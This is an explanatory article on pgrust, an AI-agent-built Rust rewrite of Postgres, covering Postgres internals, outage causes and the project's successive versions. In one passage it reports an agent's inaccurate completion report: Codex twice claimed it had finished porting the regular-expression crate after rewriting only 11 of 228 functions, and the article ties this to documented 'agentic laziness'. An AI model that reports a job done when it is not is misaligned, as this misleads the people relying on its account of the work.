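# pgrust: Michael Malis's AI-assisted rewrite of Postgres, and Dan Luu's case for more ambitious software

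## What Postgres is and why Malis set out to rewrite it

pgrust is a rewrite of the database Postgres in the programming language Rust. Michael Malis started it in April 2026 and now builds it with a friend, Jason Seibel, using coding agents: AI models that write, run and correct code by themselves. In October 2026 the programmer Dan Luu, in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build* (2026), used pgrust to argue that people can now take on software that was until recently too large to attempt. The latest release, v0.4-beta, came out on October 22, 2026. Malis (2026), in *pgrust v0.4-beta*, calls it experimental and tells users to keep any data they cannot afford to lose in ordinary Postgres. Its speed is in dispute. Malis (2026), in *Programming at Light Speed*, puts its new query engine at up to three times the speed of ClickHouse, a database made for analysis, on ClickHouse's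 own benchmark. Alexey Milovidov of ClickHouse, in *Remove pgrust*, has proposed striking pgrust from that benchmark, alleging that it relies on code written for the individual test queries and on stored results.

Postgres, or PostgreSQL, is a relational database. It stores data in tables, which other programs read and change by sending it queries in a language called SQL. The project dates to the 1980s, is open source, and has become the default database for startups. According to Malis's launch post, *pgrust* (2026), it has around a million lines of C code. That code implements SQL and a second programming language, provides more than 100 built-in data types, lets many queries work on the same data at once, and protects the data if the power fails halfway through an operation.

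### What happens to a query

A query such as `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30`, which returns the name of every user over 30, reaches Postgres as text. The parser checks the grammar and turns the text into a structure that the rest of the program can use. If the query refers to a view, a saved query that looks like a table, a rewriting step replaces the view with the real tables behind it.

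The planner then chooses how to run the query. SQL specifies what the user wants but not how to get it, and there is usually more than one way. Postgres could read the whole users table and test each row or, if someone has built an index on age, go straight to the rows that match. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the planner works out the possible paths, estimates how much work each would take and picks the one that would take the least. Reading the whole table takes less work if almost everyone in it is over 30, but using the index takes less if only a handful of people are. The planner makes these estimates from statistics that Postgres gathers about each column, so poor statistics lead to poor plans.

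The executor runs the plan. It gets rows from the storage layer, drops the ones that fail the test and returns the names. The storage layer keeps the tables on disk and holds recently used parts of them in memory.

Queries that change data need one more step, because the operating system normally keeps newly written data in memory for a while before putting it on disk, and a power cut in that interval would erase it. Postgres therefore records changes in a log and calls fsync, an operating-system function that forces the data onto the disk, before it reports success to the user.

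A rewrite has to reproduce all of this behavior, and Postgres comes with a regression suite that checks much of it. The suite is a collection of SQL queries with the expected output of each. Postgres developers run it to see whether a change has broken something. Malis runs the same queries through pgrust and compares the results. According to pgrust's later README, the suite for Postgres 18.3 has more than 46,000 queries. Passing them is good evidence that pgrust gives the same answers as Postgres to those queries, but much weaker evidence that it behaves like Postgres after a power cut or under heavy traffic.

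### Processes, threads and two languages

Many programs usually connect to a database at once. PostgreSQL's *How Connections Are Established* describes a supervisor process, the postmaster, that listens for connection requests and starts a new process for each connection. Each process has private memory, which the operating system stops other processes from accessing. Threads are separate streams of work inside one process, and they share its memory. They start faster than processes and can pass data to each other with little overhead, but a stray write by one thread can damage the data of all the others.

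Malis attributes Postgres's use of processes to history and to this isolation. The isolation is limited because the processes share some memory. When one crashes, Postgres restarts the others in case the crash corrupted that memory. People have talked for years about moving Postgres to threads, but nothing concrete has come of it because the change would affect nearly every part of the code.

Postgres is written in C, which gives programmers direct control over memory. A C program can keep using the address of a piece of data after releasing the memory, or write past the end of a list, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) often accepts such code. These errors can cause crashes, security holes or silent data corruption. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and which other parts may use it, and it rejects code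 that breaks the rules. It also rejects code in which two threads could change the same data without coordination.

Some low-level code cannot satisfy those rules, so Rust lets programmers mark code as unsafe, which lifts some of the checks and makes the programmer responsible for what the compiler cannot guarantee. A program written almost entirely in unsafe Rust is about as risky as the C it replaces. Rust also compiles code in units called crates, which cannot depend on each other in a circle. Postgres's C code is full of circular dependencies, so its structure cannot carry over to Rust crates unchanged.

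### Malis, Seibel and Luu

Before starting pgrust, Malis spent years at the analytics company Heap running a Postgres cluster with more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. He has also written dozens of blog posts on Postgres's internals. He was later chief executive of Freshpaint, a 120-person company that, according to Postgres FM's *Michael Malis*, he founded. Seibel worked with him on the later versions of pgrust, and the project's site credits them both.

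Luu writes technical essays, many of them on testing and performance. He knows Malis, so he is not a detached judge of pgrust. He writes that he trusted the project for that reason, and that he looked into it only for the essay. He adds that if he hadn't known Malis, he would have taken it for another low-quality AI rewrite.

### The four causes of outages

In *The four horsemen behind thousands of Postgres outages*, Malis (2026) names the problems he wants pgrust to fix: vacuuming, connection limits, bad query plans and JSON. He bases the list on his own experience and on conversations with startups, especially those without a database specialist. He doesn't count outages by cause, so the list should be read as an experienced operator's judgment.

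**Vacuuming.** When a user deletes a row, Postgres marks it as deleted but leaves it in place, partly so that it can undo the deletion. A background job called the vacuum later removes these rows and frees the space. The vacuum has to read a lot of data, which slows down queries that need the same disk. If an administrator slows the vacuum to protect those queries, deleted rows may build up faster than the vacuum can remove them.

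A worse problem comes from how Postgres numbers its transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect as a whole or not at all. Each row carries the ID of the transaction that wrote it, and Postgres compares IDs to decide which rows a query should see. The IDs have 32 bits, so the numbering starts over after about four billion, which Malis gives as the limit. The practical limit is about half that, because Postgres treats the IDs as a circle, with half of them in the past of the current transaction and half in its future. A server that handles 1,000 write transactions a second uses up 2.1 billion IDs in 25 days, and one that handles 10,000 a second does so in two and a half days.

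If a row still had its original ID at that point, Postgres would treat it as a row from the future and hide it. The vacuum prevents this by marking old rows as permanently in the past, so their IDs can be reused. If the vacuum falls too far behind, Postgres stops accepting writes to avoid corrupting data, and a business that depends on the database has an outage. Malis would bet that this has caused thousands or tens of thousands of outages, and he links to accounts of trouble at Sentry and Mailchimp.

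He is considering two remedies. One is an existing patch that widens the IDs to 64 bits, enough for hundreds of millions of years at 1,000 transactions a second. Postgres's developers have hesitated to adopt it because it breaks compatibility with older versions and adds 32 bits to every row, or about 4 gigabytes for a billion rows. The other is to replace the vacuum with an undo log, like the one in Oracle's database. Meanwhile, Postgres has improved its vacuum. In version 19, released on November 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026), several workers can clean a table's indexes in parallel, and a scoring system picks the tables that need attention first. These changes should help the vacuum keep up, but Postgres still depends on it.

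**Connection limits.** A Postgres server turns away new connections once it reaches a set maximum, and an application that can't reach its database is down. Changing the limit requires a restart, so a team that sets it too low may have to restart at a bad time. Many teams run another program, such as PgBouncer, in front of Postgres to share out the connections, which Malis calls a partial fix. The limit exists largely because each connection needs its own process. Starting processes also adds overhead when Postgres splits a single query among several of them, so it does this only for long-running queries, where the speedup outweighs the overhead.

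pgrust uses threads instead. Malis argues that Rust's compile-time checks take away the danger of letting connections share memory. For memory errors in safe code this is right. It does not help when memory runs out, since an operating system that kills a process takes all of its threads with it. The makers know of this weak point: Malis lists memory as a known limitation of v0.4-beta, which may refuse a few analytical queries rather than exhaust the server.

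**Bad query plans.** Postgres has dozens of algorithms for running queries, and its planner chooses among them. Malis estimates that the wrong choice can make a 10-millisecond query take 10 minutes. At one company where he worked, the planner kept choosing nested loop joins, which combine two tables by searching the second again for each row of the first. This is quick for ten rows but can be extremely slow for ten million. The team had to switch off nested loops for the whole database.

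Malis complains that Postgres, unlike MySQL, has nothing like planner hints, which let users steer a particular query. That is true only of Postgres without add-ons. The extension pg_hint_plan (2026) reads hints from comments in the SQL and supports Postgres 14 to 19. Postgres 19 also includes its own extension for stabilizing the choice of plan, pg_plan_advice, and a companion that stores the advice and automatically applies it to matching queries. The complaint is therefore much weaker than it was in May. Malis wants to go further than hints, with a planner that detects when a 10-millisecond query suddenly takes 10 seconds, checks whether the plan or the statistics have changed, and corrects itself. He had not yet built it in May.

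**JSON** is a format for data without fixed columns, and Postgres can store a whole JSON document in one column, of a type called jsonb. The planner has no detailed statistics on what is inside. If one event in a million is a refund, and the event type is stored inside a jsonb document, the planner can't tell that refunds are rare. It guesses how many rows will match, and may choose a plan suited to a very different number. Malis blames JSON for much of the nested-loop trouble, and it caused a lot of problems at Heap, which used it heavily. pgrust v0.4-beta addresses the cause by gathering statistics on the contents of jsonb columns.

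pgrust's original README has a further complaint, that Postgres has more than 350 settings and does not tune itself. One of them, work_mem, caps the memory for operations such as sorting. If an administrator sets it too low, queries spill to disk and slow down; if too high, a burst of large queries can exhaust the machine. Because pgrust runs as a single process it can see all of its memory use at once, and v0.4-beta adjusts the amount automatically.

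### Why Rust came first

Several of these problems go back to early design decisions. Malis (2026), in *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics*, points out that Postgres was designed when disks were the main bottleneck, whereas many datasets now fit in memory. The old design is a reason to change Postgres, but it doesn't explain why anyone would translate a million lines of its code into another language first.

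Malis's *Postgres in Rust* (2026) explains that he and Seibel want to show that AI can help build a much better Postgres, but they think AI still makes a lot of mistakes. In C, a memory mistake can stay hidden until it corrupts someone's data. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs, and a coding agent can read the error message and try again. They therefore decided to move Postgres to Rust first and add the improvements afterward.

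The argument applies to some kinds of mistake more than others. The compiler can't check whether a query gives the right answer, so code that returns the wrong rows can still compile. In the first week, for example, Malis hit a timing error in the storage code that kept some changes from reaching the disk. Rust reduces the need for testing but doesn't remove it, and the benefit shrinks as a version contains more unsafe code. Malis writes that the speed of the fifth version has begun to support the argument. It does show that agents can make deep changes to the Rust code, but nobody has given the same agents the same task in C, so we don't know whether they would have done worse there.

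Malis and Seibel went through five versions in about four months. The first stalled after about a month. Malis gives no dates for the second and third, but they came before June 23, when he and Seibel archived the old public code to make way for the fourth. By July 15, Postgres Weekly (2026) was reporting that pgrust passed the whole regression suite. The fifth version came out as v0.2 in the last week of July.

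| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| pgrust-og | April 2026 |
| c2rust version | May–June 2026 |
| pgrust-idiomatic | May–June 2026 |
| pgrust-fabled | June 2026 |
| pgrust-fast | July 2026 |

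## The first attempt: building the database feature by feature

Malis started the first version, pgrust-og, in early April 2026. He wanted a program he could run at every stage, and he saw two ways to build it. He could keep Postgres running and replace its C components with Rust ones, one at a time, or he could write a new database with his own version of each component. He chose the second because Postgres's components depend on each other so heavily that he thought the first would be hard even to begin.

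### A working database in three hours

On the first day, Malis wanted to get a program running queries so he could compare its answers with those of Postgres. This required a storage layer, a parser, an executor, and a way for several queries to use the same data at once. He used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 in fast mode. For each component, he pointed Codex at the Postgres source code, asked it to explain how the component worked, and then built a minimal version with it in Rust. According to his launch post, *pgrust*, the program ran real SQL queries after a little over three hours. By the end of the day it could create tables, change and join the data in them, sort the results, and commit or undo a transaction.

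Malis supervised this part closely. In *Postgres in Rust*, he says he asked Codex to plan each subsystem, sent the plan back where it fell short, and then let Codex carry it out. He also read the code thoroughly because these were the core systems. He counts the parser, planner, executor and about 15 other subsystems as the core, and says he had nearly all of them within a couple of days. But the launch post, which he wrote much closer to the events, places the planner after the first week's speed tests.

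Those tests were small experiments to see whether a new design could beat Postgres at all. With threads, pgrust-og ran individual queries three times as fast as Postgres on a small dataset held in memory. Rust's regular expression engine, which searches text for patterns, was ten times as fast as the one in Postgres on some simple benchmarks. Malis warns that both results come from very specific cases and an early version of the code, so they are weak evidence of how fast pgrust-og is overall.

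Malis spent the rest of the week on bugs, mostly in storage and concurrency. The timing error that kept changes from reaching the disk showed up as missing rows or, in other cases, an extra row. For bugs like this, he first asked Codex to find the cause and write a short test that triggered it. If Codex couldn't, he ran the existing test repeatedly, looking for conditions that made the failure more frequent. Once he could trigger a bug reliably, the cause was usually easier to find.

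### From one agent to seventeen

In the second week Malis tried to pass as much of the regression suite as he could. There was a lot to add, since Postgres has nearly 500 SQL keywords and more than 3,000 built-in functions. He started with the big gaps: JSON, the mathematical functions, and PL/pgSQL, Postgres's second language. Codex was very good at these, often getting half of a feature's tests to pass in one go. The amount of code jumped on April 10.

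Two days later, progress had slowed. Malis had moved on to smaller features, and some of them were harder than the big ones. Codex took longer to add support for attaching comments to tables than it had taken for most of JSON support. He concluded that a feature's size is a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent to build. JSON support is mostly new code that can be added alongside the existing code. To add table comments, an agent has to understand and change several existing parts of the program, because the parser has to accept the comment, the database has to store it with its other records about the table, and dropping the table has to remove it.

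Malis was also bored. He would ask for a feature and then wait for Codex to finish it, which took about five minutes according to the launch post and hours according to the later retrospective. He had avoided running several agents at once because he expected trouble coordinating them. But with the foundation in place, many of the missing features were mostly independent of each other, and on April 13 he installed Conductor, a program for managing several agents. It gives each agent a separate working copy of the code, so one agent's half-finished changes don't break another's work.

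On the first day, Malis gave each agent a whole feature. One worked on storing oversized values, another on date functions and a third on views. In two or three hours they wrote tens of thousands of lines. He then spent another two hours merging the results into one program. The features seemed separate to a user, but each required changes to the parser, planner and executor, and the agents had changed the same places in different ways. Malis had to resolve these conflicts one feature at a time.

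The next day Malis had each agent take a small slice of a feature, just enough to make some more tests pass, merge it into the main code, and go on to the next slice. The working copies didn't have time to drift far apart, so most merges were easy. He got up to 17 agents before his laptop's processor became the limit.

Around this time he stopped reading most of the code. He compares this to running Freshpaint, where he would have liked to read everything but couldn't. His job as chief executive was to set guardrails and make sure he could see when something had gone wrong and why. He tried to predict which features the agents could finish unaided, and looked closely only at the others. He accepted that a lot of "dumb code" would get through, because at that stage he cared more about getting the program to work than about making it good.

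The comparison fairly describes how he spent his time, but engineers at a software company usually read each other's code even if the chief executive doesn't. In pgrust-og, the regression tests became the main check on most of what the agents wrote. These tests check whether a feature gives the right output, so they usually miss cases where two agents have solved the same internal problem in incompatible ways.

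After two weeks, pgrust-og had 250,000 lines of Rust and passed about a third of the suite. Malis also published a version that ran in the browser, with a demonstration in which the database interpreted Lisp programs.

### From a third of the tests to 96 percent

A week after the launch post, the share of passing tests had doubled to about two thirds, and the code had grown to more than 450,000 lines. In his post about that week, *pgrust update at 67 postgres compatibility and accelerating* (malisper.me), Malis compares the work to building a factory. By then he was spending much of his time finding and fixing whatever was holding up the agents.

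The processor was the worst bottleneck. With 10 to 20 agents compiling Rust and running test databases at the same time, Malis's 14-core laptop was at 80 to 100 percent load for most of the week. He found that about half of the build time was spent on the parser, which a tool generates from Postgres's grammar. The agents rarely needed to change the parser, so he moved it into its own compilation unit, which cut the time to rebuild the rest from about 60 seconds to 36. This made a large difference because every agent rebuilt the program many times a day. Disk space also ran short. Each working copy kept its own compiled files, which soon totaled more than 100 gigabytes, so Malis had all the agents share one directory for them.

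Malis says the biggest improvement came from stricter merging. The agents had been running only some of the tests before adding their slices to the main code, so it kept breaking, and agents often had to spend a couple of hours in the background at the end of each day repairing it. He set up a merge queue on GitHub, which hosts the project, to run a set of checks on each change and merge it only if it passed. The agents slowed down a little, but the main code kept working. They merged 280 sets of changes in two weeks.

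The remaining limit was Codex's usage caps. An account on the $200-a-month plan has a five-hour cap and a weekly one, and when Malis hit either, every agent on that account stopped. He ended up with eight accounts and a small tool that showed how much usage each had left. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, he tried it in fast mode and once used up an account's five-hour allowance in 15 minutes. The new model cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4, and fast mode doubled the cost again for a speedup of about 50 percent. By then his agents spent more time waiting for builds and tests than for the model, so he went back to normal speed and ran more agents.

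As Malis got to the more obscure features, the agents used fewer tokens (the chunks of text AI companies use to measure model usage) for each additional test they got to pass. He had expected progress to slow down. On one day the agents added about 90,000 lines, and the share of passing tests rose from 57 to around 67 percent. He thought the work had become easier because the foundation was finished and the remaining jobs were small and specific. He could ask an agent to write five missing functions, walk away, and come back to reasonable work.

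This seems to contradict what he had found with comments on tables, which were also a small job. The difference is probably how much existing code each job touches. A new JSON function is smaller than JSON support itself but can be almost as self-contained. If that is right, the falling cost per test was a poor guide to the remaining work, because the agents were doing the self-contained jobs first.

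At the time there was little sign of this. Malis wrote on malisper.me that he saw no reason why he couldn't reach nearly 100 percent within the week. The *pgrust* README links to snapshots from April 27, which passed 67 percent of the tests, and May 7, which passed 96 percent. In his next post, Malis reported that only a couple of issues remained.

It had taken about four weeks, and he puts the cost at $1,600, the price of eight Codex accounts for a month. That is very little for a program that produced the expected output on 96 percent of Postgres's own tests. But the figure doesn't include a month of work by someone who knew Postgres very well, and it depends on subscriptions he was using to the limit.

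### Why it stalled at the planner

The last 4 percent was roughly 1,800 queries, and the main obstacle was the planner tests. Malis calls the planner, which has about 50,000 lines of code, the most complicated part of Postgres. pgrust-og's planner could do everything Postgres's could, but it connected to the rest of the program slightly differently. Malis calls the result an "organ transplant failure".

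Planner tests are harder to pass than ordinary tests because of how Postgres judges its tests. PostgreSQL's *Test Evaluation* describes a plain text comparison between the output and a stored copy, in which even small differences count as a failure. Most queries in the suite print data, so any plan that finds the right rows will usually do. But many others use the EXPLAIN command, which prints the plan itself. To pass those, a database has to choose the same plan as Postgres and describe it in the same words. The plan can also affect ordinary tests, because many of them don't specify a row order. PostgreSQL's documentation notes that the same rows in a different order will show up as a difference, even though this is usually not a bug.

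Malis illustrates the problem with the query `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30`. Suppose that the planner has decided to read the whole table. The plan it gives to the executor is a tree of nodes, each of which does one part of the work. PostgreSQL's *The Postgres Executor* explains how the tree runs: the executor asks the top node for a row, that node asks the node below it, and so on down to the node that reads the table. Postgres needs only one node for this query, a sequential scan. pgrust-og used three. In simplified form, the two plans look like this:

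```
Postgres
  Seq Scan      table: no. 1    keep if: age > 30    return: name

pgrust-og
  Projection    return: name
    Filter      keep if: age > 30
      Seq Scan  table: "users"
```

In Postgres, the scan reads a row, checks the age and returns the name. pgrust-og splits this work among three nodes, each passing its result up to the next: the scan reads a row, the filter checks the age, and the projection keeps only the name. Both return the same names, so a test that checked only the names would pass. The three-node design is also valid, and it is common in textbooks and other databases.

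The trouble starts with the code around the plan, which relies on how the plan's nodes are structured. PostgreSQL's *plannodes.h*, the file that defines the nodes, gives every kind of node the same initial fields, including a list of what to return and a list of conditions. A function that receives a sequential scan can find the table, the condition and the output columns in that one node.

When an agent ports such a function to pgrust-og, the function has to take the scan node if it needs the table, the filter if it needs the condition, and the projection if it needs the output columns. It must also handle scans with no filter above them, because some queries have no condition. The code that calls the function has to know which of the three nodes to pass, and so do the callers of that code. Many Postgres functions take a sequential scan with a condition, and each of them needed this decision.

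The difference shows up in EXPLAIN, among other places. According to PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, the command prints a line for each node, with details such as the condition indented below it. For Malis's query, Postgres prints a sequential scan with a filter under it. A program with three nodes would naturally print a line for each, so to match the expected text it has to recognize the combination and describe it as one node. An agent can write a special case for that, but it would need others for the same mismatch under joins, sorts and subqueries.

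The two plans also identify the table differently. Postgres uses a number, the table's position in the query's list of tables, while pgrust-og used the table's name. Either works for a simple query, but a query can use the same table twice, for example to pair each user with the person who invited them, who is also in the users table. Postgres gives the two uses different numbers. The name "users" alone doesn't distinguish them, so any code that relies on the number needs a substitute.

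To fix the three-node problem, Malis would have had to rewrite every piece of code that used a scan, a filter or a projection. He found dozens of slight differences like this one. Fixing any of them would have required changes throughout the program, the kind of work the agents had had the most trouble with from the start. Working in small slices didn't help either, because no small part of the change would have left the rest of the code working.

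Malis doesn't explain how pgrust-og came to have three nodes. The order of construction may be part of the reason. According to the launch post, the executor was running queries before the planner existed, so its early plans didn't need to match Postgres's. Malis traces the failure to a more general choice, porting one feature at a time. A feature's tests specify only what the user sees, so at each step Codex could choose any internal structure that gave the right output. In later versions he ported one file at a time. A Postgres source file also specifies the internal structure, including the form of the data it exchanges with other files.

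It seems less important that Malis stopped reading the code. He had reviewed the plans for the core systems, including the planner and the executor, and says he had read their code. The three-node design was reasonable by itself, and a reviewer would have had to compare it closely with Postgres to see the problems it would cause later.

Malis might have accepted pgrust-og's remaining failures if it had only needed to return the right rows, but he wanted a replacement for Postgres that people could trust in production. He had seen from the planner how much pgrust-og differed internally from Postgres. Replication, which keeps a second copy of a database up to date, and backups were likely to have subtle differences too, and he had no idea how many. He gave up on pgrust-og without looking for them. That was a sensible judgment about risk, because a fault in a backup may go unnoticed until someone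 needs the backup. The next attempt began with a mechanical translation of Postgres's C code.

### Codex had the Postgres source

Ruohang Feng, founder of the Postgres distribution Pigsty, has described pgrust-og as a "clean-room rewrite". In *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, Feng (2026) contrasts it with the later translated version, which passed every regression test, and concludes that only the translation kept thirty years of accumulated behavior.

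Malis pointed Codex at the Postgres source on the first day and gave it access again when he asked for plans for the subsystems. This differs from a clean-room rewrite, in which programmers work from a description of what the old program does and never see its source, often to avoid accusations of copying. The README's phrase "rewritten from scratch" is accurate in that Malis started with no Rust code, but Codex had the original to work from.

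Feng is right that translation got further, and that a new design loses things a translation keeps. But both versions relied on the Postgres source code and differed in how they used it. While building pgrust-og, Codex could read every odd check and old comment in Postgres. It used the source as a reference for how features should behave, and was free to arrange the new code differently. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't show how far agents would get with only the documentation and the tests, which Malis never tried.

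## Two attempts that began from machine-translated C

After pgrust-og's trouble with the planner, Malis and Seibel wanted a version whose structure matched Postgres from the start. If the Rust corresponded line by line to the C, they could compare the two and show that pgrust did the same thing in the same way. The most direct way to get such a version was to have a program translate the C.

c2rust is an open-source program that turns C into Rust by applying fixed rules. According to its documentation, *c2rust 0.22.1*, its main goal is to preserve what the original program does, so that the program's tests still pass afterward. The output is unsafe Rust that closely mirrors the C. Turning it into safe, idiomatic Rust (the kind an experienced Rust programmer would write) ultimately takes manual work.

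### Postgres in 5.3 million lines of unsafe Rust

Seibel got c2rust to translate all of Postgres in two days. The output had 5.3 million lines, about five times as many as the original C. Malis doesn't explain the growth, but much of it probably occurred because c2rust translates each C file separately and repeats the shared definitions that each file uses.

This version passed the whole regression suite, including the planner tests that had stopped pgrust-og, and ran about as fast as Postgres. It also had the same application binary interface (ABI) as Postgres. An ABI is the set of conventions that let separately compiled programs work together, such as how a function receives its arguments and how the parts of a record are arranged in memory. Postgres extensions are add-ons, many written in C, that the server loads while it runs. Because the ABI was the same, the c2rust version could in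 principle load existing extensions unchanged. In *Postgres in Rust*, Malis writes that he and Seibel hadn't thought this was possible, though he doesn't mention trying any extensions.

The version they later released lost this ability. Its README, *pgrust*, lists existing extensions as not generally compatible. Extensions exchange C pointers and C strings with the server, and Rust code that uses these directly has to be unsafe, so making pgrust safer conflicts with keeping it compatible.

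The translation had succeeded at everything pgrust-og had trouble with, but because the code was unsafe, it had few of the benefits of Rust. A coding agent adding a feature to it would get little help from the compiler and have five times as much code to work with. Malis and Seibel planned to have Codex make the code safe bit by bit, starting from a program that already worked.

### Why one function led to hundreds

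Codex took hours to convert a single function. Malis gives the example of `makeAlias`, which creates the record Postgres needs when a query gives a table another name, as in `FROM users AS u`. This is c2rust's translation, slightly shortened:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn makeAlias(
    aliasname: *const c_char,
    colnames: *mut List,
) -> *mut Alias {
    let a = newNode(size_of::<Alias>(), T_Alias) as *mut Alias;
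    (*a).aliasname = pstrdup(aliasname);
    (*a).colnames = colnames;
    return a;
}
```

The types that start with an asterisk are raw pointers, which are bare memory addresses. The function receives the addresses of the new name and a list of column names. It gets memory for the record from `newNode`, copies the name with `pstrdup`, stores the copy and the list in the record, and returns the record's address. The compiler can't determine from this code whether the addresses are valid, which part of the program should release the memory, or whether something else might change the list. Rust therefore requires unsafe code to access the data behind a raw pointer.

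A safe version would use types that give the compiler this information. Its first line might look like this:

```rust
fn make_alias(aliasname: &str, colnames: Vec<String>) -> Alias
```

Here `&str` is text that the function borrows, `Vec<String>` is a list that it takes ownership of, and the result is the record itself instead of an address. The line is easy to write, but every function that calls `makeAlias` still passes it raw pointers and expects one back, so all of them have to change. If one of them stores the result in a larger record, that record's raw pointer field has to change too, along with all the code that uses it.

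The changes also spread to the functions that `makeAlias` calls. `newNode` and `pstrdup` both work with raw pointers, so safe code can't use them as they are. But if an agent changes `pstrdup`, it also has to change everything that calls it, and Postgres copies text in many places. Malis found that making one function safe could mean changing hundreds. Until an agent had changed them all, the program wouldn't compile and couldn't be tested.

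To contain the changes, Malis and Seibel considered keeping a safe and an unsafe version of every function, or making a function safe only if no other package called it. Malis writes that they never got any of these approaches to work that well, but he doesn't explain why.

A similar approach has worked on smaller programs. In *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an AI model splits each function into a safe inner function and a thin wrapper that accepts the old raw pointers. Existing callers keep using the wrapper, so the model can convert one function at a time, and the system undoes any conversion that breaks the program or its tests. At the end, the system switches the callers to the safe functions and removes the wrappers. The researchers tried this on 15 programs and libraries totaling about 198,000 lines. All 15 still passed their tests and had much less unsafe code.

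Wrappers could not deal with everything, though. Global variables, which code in many files can read and change, needed an agent that could edit the whole program at once. Postgres uses many global variables and is about five times as large as those 15 programs together. The failure of the gradual cleanup is therefore evidence that it was hard for Malis and Seibel to do with Codex at this scale, not that the approach can't work. It can be practical for a small program. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Translating bzip2 with c2rust* describes how developers spent a couple of months on a Rust version of the compression library bzip2, cleaning up c2rust's output and making it safe where they could.

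### A new codebase, one crate at a time

Malis then decided to leave the c2rust version alone and use it as the source for a new codebase, pgrust-idiomatic. c2rust had produced about 1,000 crates, roughly one for each C file. Agents would rewrite these one by one in safe Rust and put the results in the new codebase. They could change a function's types freely because the new function didn't have to work with its old, unsafe callers.

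The new database couldn't run until the agents had rewritten all the crates. Malis had once considered rewriting the original C code this way but thought it too risky for that reason. He changed his mind because Jarred Sumner had ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust file by file.

At first Malis directed each step himself. He asked Codex to pick a crate, port it and audit the result, and he corrected it as it went, mostly by pushing it to remove unsafe code. Codex could consult both the c2rust version and the original C. Once the process was going smoothly, he had Codex turn his feedback into three skills. Codex used `find-next-crate` to find an unported crate that depended only on crates it had already ported, and `port-crate` to rewrite it. It then used `audit-crate` to compare the new crate with both older versions, check that the Rust was idiomatic, and report any problems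 for Malis to look into. After the audit, the process repeated with the next crate.

The rule for choosing a crate means working from the bottom up. Since `makeAlias` calls `pstrdup`, the crate that contains `pstrdup` has to be ported before it, and the crate that manages memory has to be ported earlier still. An agent porting `makeAlias` can then call the finished Rust versions, and the compiler checks that it uses them correctly. Crates that depend on much of the database come near the end. Several crates are often ready at once, and because they can't depend on each other, different agents can port them in parallel. Malis tried the skills on a couple of crates, made some corrections, and then used Conductor to port many at once.

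### Eleven functions out of 228

This went well until the agents reached Postgres's regular expression code, a crate with about 16,000 lines and 228 functions. Malis asked Codex, now running GPT-5.5, to rewrite all of it. Five minutes and 185,000 tokens later, Codex reported that it was finished and had rewritten 11 functions. He told it to keep going until it had ported everything. It used 334,000 tokens and again reported that it had rewritten 11 functions.

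Malis spent about two days on other approaches. He tried porting one function at a time, and having a cheaper model write a version for a more expensive one to clean up, but made no real progress. He doesn't know why GPT-5.5 had so much trouble. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a similar problem with Claude, "agentic laziness", in which the model does part of a long job and then declares it done, for example after dealing with 35 of 50 items in a security review. According to Anthropic, this becomes more likely the longer Claude works on a complex task in one context window, the text a model can take into account at one time.

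On May 28, while Malis was stuck, Anthropic released a feature for jobs like this. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* explains that Claude writes a program that divides a job among tens or hundreds of subagents. For a port, the program might start one subagent per file, give each result to a reviewer, and start another subagent to fix whatever the reviewer finds. Each subagent has its own context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program tracks the remaining work, so finishing the job no longer depends on one agent working through a long list.

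Malis gave the regular expression code to a dynamic workflow. Claude started four subagents, one for each file, followed by a couple of reviewers, a couple of fixers and an agent to put the pieces together. The workflow finished in 30 minutes. Malis looked through the code, which seemed complete, and when he asked how many functions had been ported, Claude said all 228.

This is good evidence that the functions were there, but not that they worked. Malis doesn't mention testing them, and the regression suite needs a whole database to run. He also switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude when he switched to a workflow, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from dividing up the work.

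The disadvantage was the cost, because each subagent has to read its instructions and its part of the code, and the reviewers then read much of the same code again. Anthropic warns that workflows can use far more tokens than an ordinary session. Malis used up a subscription's five-hour allowance in minutes. He estimated that finishing the project this way would cost about ten times as much as the subscriptions. He decided it would be worth it if he could complete pgrust for under $100,000, since he reasoned that Postgres had probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That comparison favors pgrust, because its agents were working from what that money had produced.

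From then on, Malis asked Codex which crates were ready and had Claude port them in batches. He ran three to six workflows at a time, often with more than 100 subagents in total. The work went many times faster than before and, from what he could tell, reasonably well.

### Circular dependencies and seams

The rule for finding the next crate works only if some crate's dependencies are all finished, which is often not the case in Postgres. If the executor calls the storage layer to read data, and the storage layer calls the executor to report its progress, neither can come first.

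Circular dependencies aren't a problem in C. To call a function in another file, a C file needs only a declaration of the function's name and types, and a program called the linker connects the two later. Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates because it has to compile a crate's dependencies before the crate itself. It does allow them within a single crate, but so many parts of Postgres depend on each other that this would probably have meant putting much of the database into one crate.

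Malis used a workaround that Claude calls seams. One crate declares an empty slot for a function that it needs, and the crate with the function fills the slot when the program starts. For the executor and storage, a seam could look like this:

```rust
// Storage crate: does not depend on the executor
pub static PROGRESS_SLOT: OnceLock<fn()> = OnceLock::new();

pub fn read_table() {
    // Read some data, then call whatever is in the slot
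    let report = PROGRESS_SLOT.get().expect("the slot is empty");
    report();
}

// Executor crate: depends on storage
fn show_progress() { /* ... */ }

pub fn fill_slots() {
    storage::PROGRESS_SLOT.set(show_progress).expect("already filled");
}

pub fn run_query() {
    storage::read_table();
}
```

The executor depends on storage, so it can call `read_table` directly. Storage can't call the executor by name, but it can call whatever function is in `PROGRESS_SLOT`. When the program starts, it runs `fill_slots`, which puts `show_progress` in that slot. After that, each crate can call the other, although the only compile-time dependency between them is the executor's on storage.

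With seams, an agent could port the storage crate before anyone had ported the executor. The agent declared a slot for the executor's function and went on, but it had to decide which types that function would use before the function existed in Rust.

### Ten thousand seams that did not fit

Eventually the agents had ported all the code, and it compiled. Malis thought he only had to fill the slots, so he asked Claude to do it, but Claude couldn't. He then found that many slots had different types from the functions meant to fill them.

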